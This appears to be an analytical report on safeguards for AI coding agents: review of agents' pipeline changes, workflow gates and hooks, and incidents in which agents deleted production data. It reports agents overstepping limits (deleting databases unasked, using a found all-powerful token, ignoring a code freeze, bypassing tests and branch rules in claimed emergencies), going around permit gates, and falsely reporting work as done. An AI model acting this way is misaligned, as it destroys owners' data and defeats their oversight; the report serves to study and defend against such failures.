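The study detected mocks by looking for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in the names used in test code. It shows that agents use mocks somewhat more often, but not that they use too many, because it did not measure whether the tests missed faults. A team can check whether its own tests miss faults by planting one in the real code and seeing whether any test fails.

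### Changes to the pipeline itself

An agent that edits a workflow file is using control-plane authority. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, measured how often this happens and how often people merge the result. The data came from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. About 7% of the pull requests changed a pipeline's configuration. (The paper's abstract says that such files make up 3.25% of agents' file changes, but that figure covers every file in YAML, a common format for settings. Pipeline files account for about 1.1%.)

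| Agent | Merged, with pipeline changes | Merged, without pipeline changes |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.0% | 82.9% |
| Devin | 63.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Code | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Cursor | 60.0% | 65.7% |
| Copilot | 58.7% | 40.9% |
| All | 67.8% | 71.8% |

Overall, pull requests with pipeline changes merged slightly less often than others. Copilot's pull requests with pipeline changes merged more often than its others, by 17.75 percentage points according to the paper's detailed results and 15.63 according to its abstract. Ghaleb suggests that Copilot may be especially good at configuration. But Copilot's pipeline changes had the lowest merge rate of the five agents, and the gap is large only because people merged so few of its other changes. Some of those other changes may have been experiments. Cynthia and colleagues describe developers who tested agents on made-up tasks and then closed the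 pull requests.

Ghaleb also found that automated workflows succeeded about equally often with and without pipeline changes (75.6% and 74.9% of runs), and concluded that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code. The comparison can't establish this, because a pipeline change that removes a test may also make a workflow succeed more often.

### Whether anyone else reviewed the change

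The case for human review is strongest for changes to the pipeline. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied pull requests that change both a program and its deployment infrastructure, which includes workflow files, automation scripts and descriptions of servers. These pull requests made up about 4.5% of the agents' merged work in two datasets, AIDev and MOSAIC-3M, and more than 70% of them changed workflow files or other pipeline configuration.

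In the samples used for the main comparison, 43.1% of these pull requests in AIDev and 56.2% in MOSAIC-3M merged without a comment or review from anyone other than the author. Half of those merged within about 30 minutes. The paper describes them as bypassing human inspection, but the records can't show that, because the person who assigned the task may have read every line before merging without comment. The changes did lack a recorded second judgment, which the rule against approving one's own work is meant to guarantee.

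Soualhi and Suleiman also make a causal claim, that including infrastructure changes how much review an agent's pull request gets. Let T = 1 if a pull request includes infrastructure. Let Y(1) be 1 if it would merge without outside review when it includes infrastructure, and 0 otherwise, and define Y(0) the same way for the version without infrastructure. The effect they want to estimate is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1],

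the average difference that infrastructure makes to the pull requests that include it.

Nobody can observe Y(0) for the infrastructure pull requests, so the researchers paired each one with a similar pull request that changed only application code. Both pull requests in a pair came from the same agent, used the same family of programming languages, and changed the same kind of component and a similar number of application files. Either both changed tests or neither did. About a third of the infrastructure pull requests had no close enough match, so the researchers excluded them. They matched human-written pull requests in MOSAIC-3M the same way.

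| Author and dataset | Pairs | No outside review, with infrastructure | No outside review, application only | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 43.1% | 47.2% | −4.1 |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 56.2% | 42.5% | +13.7 |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 19.0% | 21.5% | −2.5 |

In the larger dataset, agents' changes that included infrastructure were slightly more likely to get outside review than similar agent changes without it. In the smaller dataset they were less likely to, but with only 80 pairs, that difference could be chance (p = 0.052). The 43.1% and 56.2% figures are rates of these merges, not estimates of a causal effect.

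The causal reading assumes conditional exchangeability, which means that among pull requests sharing the matched characteristics, those with and without infrastructure do not differ in any other way that affects review. This is doubtful because the researchers did not match on the repository, its branch rules or the purpose of the change. One pull request in a pair might come from a one-person project, where nobody else is available to review it, and the other from a company that requires approval for every merge. If solo developers are more willing to let agents edit their pipelines, a difference between projects would look like an effect of infrastructure. The researchers adjusted some of their models for popularity and lines changed, but neither shows whether a branch required approval.

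The study also includes only merged pull requests, which can make review look rarer than it was. Suppose agents open 100 pull requests with infrastructure changes. People merge 40 without review and review the other 60, rejecting 20. Unreviewed changes then make up 50% of merges (40 of 80), although only 40% of the pull requests skipped review. If reviewers reject infrastructure changes more often than other changes, leaving out rejected pull requests also distorts the comparison within pairs. A stronger design would include them and compare changes within one repository, ideally before and after its owner began requiring review.

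The paper's comparison between agents and people has similar problems. Among contributors with no formal role in the project, 82.7% of people's merged pull requests received outside review, compared with 63.6% of agents'. After adjustments, the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents. But some agents open pull requests from their own bot accounts, which may have no formal role even when a maintainer assigned the task. Some of the agents in this group may therefore have been working for maintainers who could merge the results themselves.

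The share of agents' pull requests with no recorded review depends heavily on which repositories are counted. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of all the agents' pull requests they studied, merged or not. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, the figure was only 28.9% for agents and 34.5% for people.

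AI reviewers wrote many of those reviews, but the counts imply that people helped review 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.

The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether people review agents' work less than they would review the same work from a person. But many changes to deployment infrastructure merged with no recorded review by a second person, and a repository owner can prevent that whatever the cause. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend requiring approval from someone other than the author for changes to sensitive directories, and turning off automatic merging for them. This also helps against pipeline poisoning, in which an attacker alters a workflow to run hostile code.

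### Safeguards declared in agent workflows

Agents also run inside pipelines, where a workflow can, for example, start an agent whenever someone comments on a bug report. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched about 197,000 active repositories in October 2026 and found 9,265 current workflows that start or configure a coding agent. Most appear to review changes (38.4%) or sort incoming reports (34.4%), and only 5.7% appear to write code. The table shows which safeguards the workflow files declare.

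| Safeguard | Where the researchers looked | Share declaring it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on who can trigger the workflow | Workflows triggered by issues or comments | 85% |
| Explicit permissions for the access token | The same workflows | 19% |
| Agent software fixed to an exact revision | Ready-made agent actions in the same workflows | 24% |
| Limit on who can trigger the workflow | 327 workflows that outsiders' pull requests can trigger, with possible access to secrets | 55% |
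| Custom network rules | 1,120 workflows written for GitHub's own agent system | 50.8% |
| Explicit sandbox settings | The same 1,120 workflows | 2.7% |

The 85% and 19% figures apply only to workflows triggered by issues or comments, not to all 9,265. Scheduled and manually started workflows show the opposite pattern. This makes sense because a stranger can't trigger a scheduled workflow, so its owner has less reason to list who is allowed to.

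In the workflows triggered by issues or comments, owners were much more likely to limit who could start the agent than to state what its token could do. Limiting who can start the agent keeps strangers out but doesn't protect against a mistake by the agent or a trusted user. Narrow token permissions limit the damage in either case.

A missing declaration doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. If a workflow doesn't state its token permissions, GitHub applies a default from the server's settings, which may be read-only or may also allow writing. The sandbox figure has the same limitation, because a system may use a sandbox by default. A declared safeguard may also be faulty, and the researchers read the files without observing any runs. The 55% figure is the most worrying, because it leaves about 147 workflows that an outsider's pull request can trigger with no declared limit on who may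 do so. Owners of those workflows should add the limit or keep secrets out of them.

### Who can waive a restriction

People's accounts carry out most of the merges in these records. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests. With Copilot, Cursor and Devin, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests, but automated accounts carried out fewer than 0.1% of the merges. As at the startup, the logs don't show who decided to merge, so a merge by an agent using a person's account would count as the person's.

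The people who can merge a change can often also set aside the rules for merging it. When a pull request merges with a failed or missing check, the public record usually fits several explanations:

- The branch didn't require that check.
- The server accepted a skipped or neutral result.
- Someone with the right to bypass the rule did so.
- An administrator switched the rule off for the merge and then restored it.

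In the first two cases, the gate worked as configured, but the owner may have believed it was stricter. In the last two, someone waived the rule. The studies can't establish how common each case is, but they show that a project can run a check, see it fail and still merge the change, as the developer in the Microsoft project did. Similarly, a project may expect a second reviewer on every pipeline change, but a maintainer can merge an agent's change without one unless the server enforces the rule.

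A test can fail for reasons unrelated to the change, as Cynthia and colleagues point out, so waiving a check is sometimes right. But a claim that no change merges after a failed check has to cover every account that can waive checks. Outsiders can only guess which accounts those are, but the owner can list them from the server's settings and remove the permission from any that don't need it.

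## Reports from teams that run agents under such restrictions

Outsiders can rarely see which gates a repository has in force, so detailed accounts from the people who built them are useful. Four builders published such accounts in 2026. *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a system that works through a company's software tickets. *Ouroboros* covers an agent that develops its own code. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records six weeks of mistakes by the agents that maintain a personal repository. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) recounts how a gate for a live-music app went wrong, and three other blog posts add detail.

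| System | Main restriction | Enforcement | What the builder measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calboreanu's ticket system | The stage that changes code may not verify it | Separate stages, and a tripwire for changes made during verification | Whether 152 runs ended in a valid state |
| Ouroboros | No change to its own code without a review of that exact change | A panel of AI reviewers, and a fingerprint before and after review | 1,522 reviewed attempts and 1,085 commits |
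| Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository | Any mistake likely to recur must lead to a written rule or a check | Rules files, hooks and 17 checks at each commit | 118 failures, and replays of five of them |
| Meiklejohn's app | No merge without a permit stating the change's scope, risk and evidence | A check on the server, and later a local hook | Failures of the gate, and incidents per week |

Each account covers one system, and the builder decided what counted as a failure. Only Hassanzadeh Aliabadi compares the same work with and without the restrictions, in a few small replays. Calboreanu and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi could not publish their full records, which contain clients' and personal information. The accounts are therefore good evidence that a particular fault can happen, since one case is enough, but poor evidence of how often it happens. The failures Meiklejohn reports are perhaps the easiest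 to believe, because the posts describe the author's own mistakes.

### Separating the executor from the auditor

*Context Engineering* (Calboreanu, 2026) states the rule that "the executor cannot be the auditor". If one AI tool builds something, a different tool should check it. Calboreanu reports that this caught false citations and structural gaps that self-review had missed. But the evidence comes from 200 interactions that Calboreanu carried out and graded, with no controlled comparison.

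The ticket system applies the rule to a seven-stage pipeline. One stage changes the code in an isolated copy of the repository. Another compiles the result, runs the tests and scans for vulnerabilities. If the change fails, its ticket goes back through the preparation stage before an agent can claim it again.

Verification is not supposed to change the code. If any file changes while it runs, a tripwire discards the copy and requests human intervention. Without the tripwire, a verifier could repair a fault and then pass its own repair, which nobody else had checked. This could happen by accident, because the security scan includes a tool that can fix some of the problems it finds. The tripwire detects only changes made during verification, so it would not detect a test that the executor had weakened beforehand.

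The system also decides which changes need a person. Changes of under 50 lines get a standard review, those of 50 to 200 lines get extra verification, and larger ones need human review. As noted earlier, a line count says little about risk. A second rule uses a similarity score,

s = 0.6 × SM + 0.4 × J,

where SM measures how closely the characters of two texts match in sequence and J is the share of their distinct words that they have in common. Within approved types of task, a score of at least 0.83 can make a change eligible to merge without a person. Scores from 0.50 to 0.83 go to human review, and lower ones go back to intake.

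The score helps the system match a work item to an existing ticket, but it doesn't measure whether the fix is right, or even whether the two texts describe the same change. Suppose one ticket reads "charge sales tax on food in the online basket" and another reads "do not charge sales tax on food in the online basket". Comparing them character by character gives SM = 0.93 and J = 0.82, so s is about 0.88, high enough for an automatic merge. A team could use such a score to find duplicate tickets, but should base merge decisions on checks of the code.

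In *Ouroboros*, language models audit each change the agent proposes to its own code. If too few of them respond, the result cannot count as a pass. Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 20% of flaws and any one of them can block a change, 0.8% of flaws get through when their misses are independent, and 20% when they all miss the same ones. *Ouroboros* acknowledges that its reviewers may share blind spots with the agent.

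Meiklejohn's permits separated the executor and auditor roles less well. The agent wrote its own permit, specifying which files it could change, how risky the change was, and which of the approved test commands would serve as evidence. The server reran those commands, but the agent had chosen them.

### What 152 clean runs can establish

All 152 runs in Calboreanu's first evaluation ended in a valid terminal state. Suppose each run does so with probability θ, independently of the others. The chance that all 152 do is θ¹⁵². The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the value of θ at which that chance is only 2.5%:

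θ = 0.025^(1/152) ≈ 0.976.

The data are therefore compatible with a success rate as low as 97.6%, or about one failure in every 42 runs.

Many teams would want a much lower failure rate for a pipeline that can change production code. To bound the rate below 0.1% at the same level, they would need n clean runs with

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.025, so n ≥ ln 0.025 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,700.

A stage that runs every hour would need about five months without a failure. It would also have to stay the same throughout, because runs of an old version are weak evidence about a new one. Calboreanu's 152 runs date from when the system worked in batches. The system has since moved to continuous schedules and gone from eleven stages to seven, and the model changed from GPT-5.4 to Claude during the study.

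A run can also break the rules and still end in a valid terminal state. Calboreanu counts a run as successful if it did not end in an unrecoverable state. A run that merged the shop's tax fix after a failed test, recorded the result and finished normally would meet that definition, and so would a run that correctly refused the merge.

To measure compliance with a rule, a team would have to count how often a run could have broken it. If a check failed in only 30 of the 152 runs, only those 30 would test the rule against merging after a failure. Even with no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate would be about 12% (1 − 0.025^(1/30)). The paper doesn't report how often checks failed, how often the tripwire fired or how many large changes people reviewed. Proof that every merge has to pass through the gate is stronger evidence for an invariant than a long series of successful runs.

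Calboreanu counts six of ten security tickets as completed autonomously, but a person wrote the code change for two of the six. The pipeline assigned, tracked and verified those two tickets.

### Fingerprints and protected rules in Ouroboros

Files can change during a review. Suppose another process changes the payment code while reviewers are reading the shop's tax fix. If the agent then commits all pending changes, it will include the payment change, which the review didn't cover.

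Ouroboros prevents this by comparing fingerprints before and after each review, as described earlier. Any new edit also cancels earlier reviews. The agent can hand work to subagents, but they edit separate copies and cannot commit to the live system. The parent agent checks which files they touched before combining their work. The remaining risk is an edit between the second fingerprint and the commit. A system can close that gap by committing the stored content it fingerprinted instead of the current working copy.

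The reviewers judge each change against a constitution, a document of numbered principles that the agent reloads from disk for every task. The agent cannot alter this document with ordinary write tools and may not delete the core principles. Some controls are outside the code that the agent develops. A separate supervisor handles the emergency stop command before it reaches the agent, and the agent cannot raise its own spending limit with its ordinary tools.

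The review code is in the repository that the agent can change. The owner chooses one of three modes. The strictest blocks all edits to the repository, the middle one protects only the governance files, and the most permissive allows edits even to protected files if they pass review. In the most permissive mode, the review panel could approve a change that weakens the panel itself. Each version of the review code would then depend on a review by the previous version, so one bad approval could affect every later one. Moving the review code into the supervisor would remove this risk, but the agent could then no longer improve it.

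The longest-running public copy of Ouroboros, named Hope, had operated for 161 days by August 2026. It had made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit its own code and 1,085 commits, and the reviewers had recently blocked 63.5% of attempts. If every commit came from a separate reviewed attempt, 71% of attempts passed overall, so either the reviewers have become much stricter or the counts cover different events. The high block rate shows that the reviewers do refuse changes, but it doesn't show whether they refuse the right ones.

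An additional reviewer can examine how a change affects the whole repository, but the owner can choose a mode that skips this review. The evidence record includes the owner's setting, so a later reader can tell which kind of review a change received.

### Written rules and commit-time checks

Meiklejohn built the permit gate because written rules had not worked. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a rules file that had grown past 500 lines, mostly in response to earlier mistakes. The agent could also save notes for later sessions. In one session it used administrator rights to merge a fix without waiting for the tests, apologized, and then pushed another change directly to the main branch. Meiklejohn counted no cases in which the saved notes had prevented a mistake, though the true number could be higher because prevented mistakes usually leave no trace. Removing administrator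 rights from the agent's account would have blocked the merge whether or not the agent remembered the rule.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's records cover a repository in which three agent tools edit job applications, language notes and deadlines. Before each commit, a program runs 17 checks for problems such as dead links, wrong counts, forbidden punctuation and passwords. Of the 118 recorded failures, 23 led to a new or revised written rule and 38 to code, such as a hook, a check or a script. For the other 57, someone only corrected the affected file.

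The same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases and did not recur for at least a week in 8. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, often because the study ended too soon. The paper doesn't report recurrence separately for written rules and checks, so readers can't tell from the ledger which worked better.

The replays offer some evidence. For each one, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi restored the repository to its state just before a fix, gave an agent the original task, and then repeated the test with only that fix added. The table shows how often the failure occurred. The first four rows show results for Claude Sonnet 5.5. That model declined the fifth task, so the last row shows results for the older Sonnet 4.5.

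| Failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left outdated counts in the documentation | Commit-time check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used a forbidden dash in a letter | Commit-time check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Destroyed unsaved work | Hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

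In the first row, the check rejected the commit and listed which numbers were wrong, and the agent corrected them. This is the only clear difference in the table, and it could still be luck. If the check made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that all three failures fell in the group without it.

The rows also cover different problems. A program can count files, but it can't easily tell whether a time estimate is sensible, so the checks handled easier problems. The forbidden dash gives a fairer comparison because a written ban was in force in every run. Two older Claude models still used the dash in 2 of 12 letters. One of those letters went into the repository because the check was off. The check rejected the commit containing the other, and the agent then removed the dash.

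The checks caused problems of their own. A hook that matched the text of dangerous commands blocked a harmless edit that quoted one, and missed the same command when it was written differently. A sandbox limits dangerous commands however they are worded. In another case, an agent removed a personal identifier from a file and then wrote it into the log entry about the removal, where the scanner didn't look.

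A check can also shift a problem elsewhere. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check that limits the size of the main rules file after it had grown from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks. The file shrank to 1,927 words the same day, but the text moved to other instruction files, and the total kept growing until a manual cleanup.

### Gates that deadlock

Meiklejohn's permit gate began as a check on the server. Agents still opened pull requests without permits, so Meiklejohn added a hook to block pushes without one. But someone had to install the hook in each copy of the repository, and an agent working on something else had little reason to install it. By April 2026, agents had skipped, broken or gone around the permit nine times.

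The repairs introduced further faults. For riskier changes, the permit needed a proof file containing test results and a fingerprint of the files tested. The hook refreshed this file before each push but didn't check whether anyone had committed the new version, so outdated proofs reached the server. The next repair made the hook refuse a push if any file had uncommitted changes. The result was a loop:

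1. An agent commits its work and tries to push.
2. The hook reruns the tests and writes a new proof file.
3. The hook finds that the new proof file is uncommitted and refuses the push.
4. The agent commits the proof file and tries again, which leads back to step 2.

Each requirement was reasonable, but together they blocked every push, including one that would repair the hook. Blocking every push satisfied the safety rule that no push may carry an outdated proof, but it destroyed liveness.

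Meiklejohn fixed the problem by stopping the hook from changing files. A more general fix is to store test results outside the files they describe, as GitHub does when it attaches a result to a revision. A model checker could also have found the loop, and it could find the trap in FORGE's 1,000-line rule. An easier precaution is to send a harmless change through a new gate before making the gate compulsory.

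Where the gate runs also affects how hard it is to fix. The owner of a local hook can fix it before pushing. If a required check on the server deadlocks, an administrator has to lift the requirement, which is another reason to keep the emergency bypass described earlier.

A gate can delay a repair even without a deadlock. During a concert in April, every page of Meiklejohn's app went blank because an agent had added an animation that crashed pages once they finished loading. The change had a valid permit, and it passed the tests because they checked only the loading screen. Undoing it through a pull request would have taken about ten minutes of checks, so Meiklejohn restored earlier versions directly through the hosting service. This was possible only because the gate did not cover every route to production.

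Ouroboros avoids this problem by letting a rollback skip review if it restores a version that has already passed. Every version that goes live has still passed review, so the invariant holds. A team could adopt the same rule for deployments but still require review for old versions that have known vulnerabilities or no longer match the database.

Calboreanu's system uses time limits to keep a stuck agent from holding up the rest. A routine run of the code-changing stage has 45 minutes, after which the system discards any unfinished work and returns the ticket to the queue. This keeps the pipeline moving without letting an unverified change through, unlike a gate that opens after repeated refusals.

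### Deciding whether to keep a gate

Meiklejohn removed the permit gate a week after the outage. *The Tax on the Happy Path* (Meiklejohn, 2026) explains that the gate had failed four times in about 100 recent runs, each time because of a test that also failed in the ordinary checks. The gate had never blocked a change for exceeding its declared scope.

The gate required more testing as the amount of work grew. The proof's fingerprint covered all the files, so each update from the main branch made the proof outdated, and the agent had to rerun the full test suite. In a busy week this could happen five or six times on one branch, and the server then ran the same tests again. One retest per update is worthwhile, but the second was redundant. A merge queue would have needed only the server's run.

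The record supports removing the duplicate tests more strongly than it supports removing the scope limit. There were no scope violations in 100 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Agents may have stayed within their declared scope because they knew the gate would check it. However, since they declared the scope themselves, the limit probably offered little protection.

Narrower guardrails did not remove the need for supervision. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) counts 52 new guardrails in two weeks, each added in response to a particular incident. One hook blocked any push unless the browser tests had run since the latest commit. Recorded incidents still rose from 22 in the first week to 34 in the second. In about half of them, the agent had reported that something worked when it didn't. After one redesign, 543 tests passed, but the main banner was a black rectangle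 and some of the buttons did nothing.

The rise doesn't show that the guardrails failed, because Meiklejohn doesn't say how much work the agent did each week or how many incidents the guardrails prevented. The count also depends on how hard people look for failures. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, 35 of the 118 failures were found in a single day of audits. Outdated documentation made up 41% of all failures, but 16% if that day is excluded.

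Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and repeating the original task without the rule after an upgrade. The 30 main replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. The method is a cheap way to find written rules that a newer model no longer needs, although three runs are too few to be conclusive.

The same test is a poor reason to remove a hook meant to prevent permanent loss. In the replay about unsaved work, the agent never tried the destructive command in six runs, so the hook had nothing to block. Six runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 46%. In ordinary sessions over about three and a half weeks, the same hook blocked all four attempted force pushes and 13 of 19 commands that would have deleted whole directories.

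## What happened in documented failures

In several public incidents, a coding agent deleted live data or emptied a repository's main branch. In each case, a restriction that could have stopped the agent was missing, existed only as an instruction, or covered only some of the ways to perform the same action.

| Incident | What the agent did | What could have stopped it | Why it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
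| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a production database during a code freeze | Separate databases for development and production | Both used one database, and the freeze was only an instruction |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Reportedly deleted and rebuilt a live environment | Approval by two people | The agent had its operator's permissions, which were too broad |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a production volume and its backups | A narrow credential, or a delay before deletion | The token covered the whole account, and the delay applied only in the dashboard |
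| Karakun, August 2026 | Deleted every file on two main branches | Branch protection | The owner had left it off |

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their reservations. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened on Friday, April 24, 2026, when the coding tool Cursor was working in PocketOS's staging environment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

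1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
2. It looked for a way to do so and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway a single deletion request with that token, and Railway carried it out at once.
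4. The volume held the production database. The backups disappeared along with it, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

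Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's post announcing the recovery. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps offsite copies for disasters and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. A usable copy therefore existed throughout the weekend, and most of the delay came from reaching someone who could restore it.

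Press accounts disagree about the outcome, probably because many relied on Crane's first post, which came before the recovery. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treats the loss of three months of data as permanent, and Techzine also reports that PocketOS could not fully recover it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists "significant data loss". Crane and Railway agree that the data was recovered, which is better evidence because they had opposing interests and the most direct knowledge.

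The sources also disagree about the cause. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". If so, the request was ambiguous, like those in UnderSpecBench, and clearer wording might have prevented the deletion. But Crane's account contains no such command, and Abdelwahab writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

Written rules did not prevent the deletion. The agent later quoted one that forbade destructive Git commands, but deleting a storage volume isn't a Git command. Railway had a suitable safeguard in its dashboard, which held every deletion for 48 hours so that the user could undo it, but the older API that the agent used had no such delay. This was a failure of complete mediation, because only one of the two routes to the same deletion had the safeguard.

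Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and now delays the deletion of backups too. This is a good remedy because it makes deletions reversible without anyone having to judge whether a request is sensible. However, it works only if someone notices within 48 hours, and only for deletions that Railway carries out. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same recovery after a command inside a working database destroyed its tables. The accepted reply was that Railway could not undo commands inside a database unless the customer had set up backups.

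Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion through a separate channel. An agent can type a name, so only the separate channel would meet this requirement.

### Karakun

The PocketOS agent chose a destructive action, but an agent can also empty a repository while trying to undo a small mistake. Karakun, a software company, published a developer's account of this happening in two personal projects. The developer had asked Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to write a script to tidy a build configuration file. The script had a bug, and the agent wrote a test for it.

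| Step | What the tools reported | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran its test | The test ran | Loading the script also ran it, so it wrote invalid settings to two repositories and pushed them to their main branches |
| The agent reverted the bad commits | Success | It was using copies that held only the latest commit, so Git treated that commit as having created every file and marked them all for deletion |
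| The agent committed and pushed the result | Success | The main branches lost 151 and 723 files |
| One push triggered a production deployment | The build failed | The hosting service kept the previous version online |

The agent then made complete copies of the repositories, restored all the files and told the developer what it had done. It had not noticed the deployment. If the empty repository had produced a working build, that build could have replaced the live site.

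No command failed between the faulty revert and the push. A success code from Git means that Git carried out the command, not that the result makes sense. The agent had chosen an option that pauses before committing, but it didn't look at the pending changes. A one-line summary of them would have shown 151 or 723 deletions. Auto mode's classifier didn't intervene, and each command looked ordinary by itself.

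The projects had no branch protection. The developer had left it off because nobody else pushed to them, and had accepted the risk of an occasional bad push. That was reasonable until an agent began pushing too. The developer believes that requiring a pull request with passing checks would have stopped both the invalid settings and the deletions. This is plausible even though deleting every file would also delete the workflow that runs the checks, because GitHub blocks a merge when a required check has not reported a result.

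The developer also tested whether written rules would have been enough. An agent given the original task without any rules avoided the original mistake in all five runs, so the developer dropped two rules written in response to that mistake, although five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 52%. A rule to use pull requests worked for a routine change. But when the prompt described a production outage that was blocking the team, the agent pushed its fix straight to the main branch in 2 of 7 runs because it decided the emergency justified an exception.

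Both of those fixes were correct, and the agent may have judged well, but the rule still failed as an invariant. The developer then added a local hook that refuses pushes to the main branch from an agent's session. In 18 further emergency runs, no agent changed the main branch. An agent could still get around the hook deliberately, so the developer recommends protecting the branch on the server first.

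### Replit

In the best-known earlier case, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes to production. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, it nevertheless ran destructive commands that deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then returned a message saying that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data.

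The freeze existed only in the conversation, and nothing in Replit's platform enforced it. The more basic problem was that the development and live versions of the app used the same database, which Lemkin had not realized, so any experiment the agent ran could change live records. Even a careful agent would have struggled to follow a rule against touching production, because it had no other database to work in.

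Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases and add a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze. An enforced freeze would block every deployment and every write to production until a named person lifted it.

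In July 2025, heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Replit's separation of development and production databases was in beta testing and should reach every user within weeks. Some older apps took longer, and Replit's *Development and production databases* still explains how to recognize an app whose development and production versions share a database.

Under Replit's current design, the agent can read a copy of the production data but can't change the production database. It can still change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and publishing the app applies that change to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them, so the protection depends partly on whether the user reads the warning. The protection covers only databases that Replit manages, so an owner who connects the app to an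 outside database has to protect that one separately.

### Amazon

Large companies with established controls can have similar failures. In December 2025, an outage in one region affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. According to The Decoder's summary, the Financial Times attributed the outage to an Amazon coding agent that had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) identifies the agent as Kiro and puts the outage at 13 hours. Kiro normally needed approval from two people before pushing changes, but here it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

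Amazon rejects this account. In a statement, it attributes the outage to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also calls a report of a second AWS incident "entirely false".

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible, because the agent could have chosen the deletion and the misconfigured role could have allowed it. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what the agent did, so it doesn't answer the newspaper's central claim. But Amazon is right that the role needed fixing whoever used it, and the company has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Kiro's built-in invariants would not have helped, because they can't narrow a role that someone has set too broadly elsewhere.

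### Credentials broader than the task

All four agents had credentials that allowed more actions than their tasks required. A mistake can lead to any action the credentials allow, so the avoidable risk comes from the permitted actions that the task doesn't need. Narrowing an agent's credentials doesn't make mistakes less likely, but it limits how much damage each one can do.

At PocketOS, the task needed access only to staging, but the token the agent found gave it access to everything in Crane's account. Either of two precautions could have prevented the deletion. Railway would have refused the request if the token had worked only for domains, and the agent would have had no token to send if its sandbox had hidden files unrelated to the task. Hiding unrelated files seems worthwhile, since one agent in Dhuri's experiment also readily used a powerful token it had found.

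Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that users could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process made the broadest kind the easiest to choose. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not which actions it allows, so a token for managing production domains could probably still have deleted production storage.

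Railway also offers a separate connection for AI tools, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of actions. Abdelwahab claims that an agent can't "go rogue" there. This may be true of the connection itself, but an agent that finds an old token on the same machine can use that instead. An owner who switches to a safer connection should also revoke the credentials for the old one.

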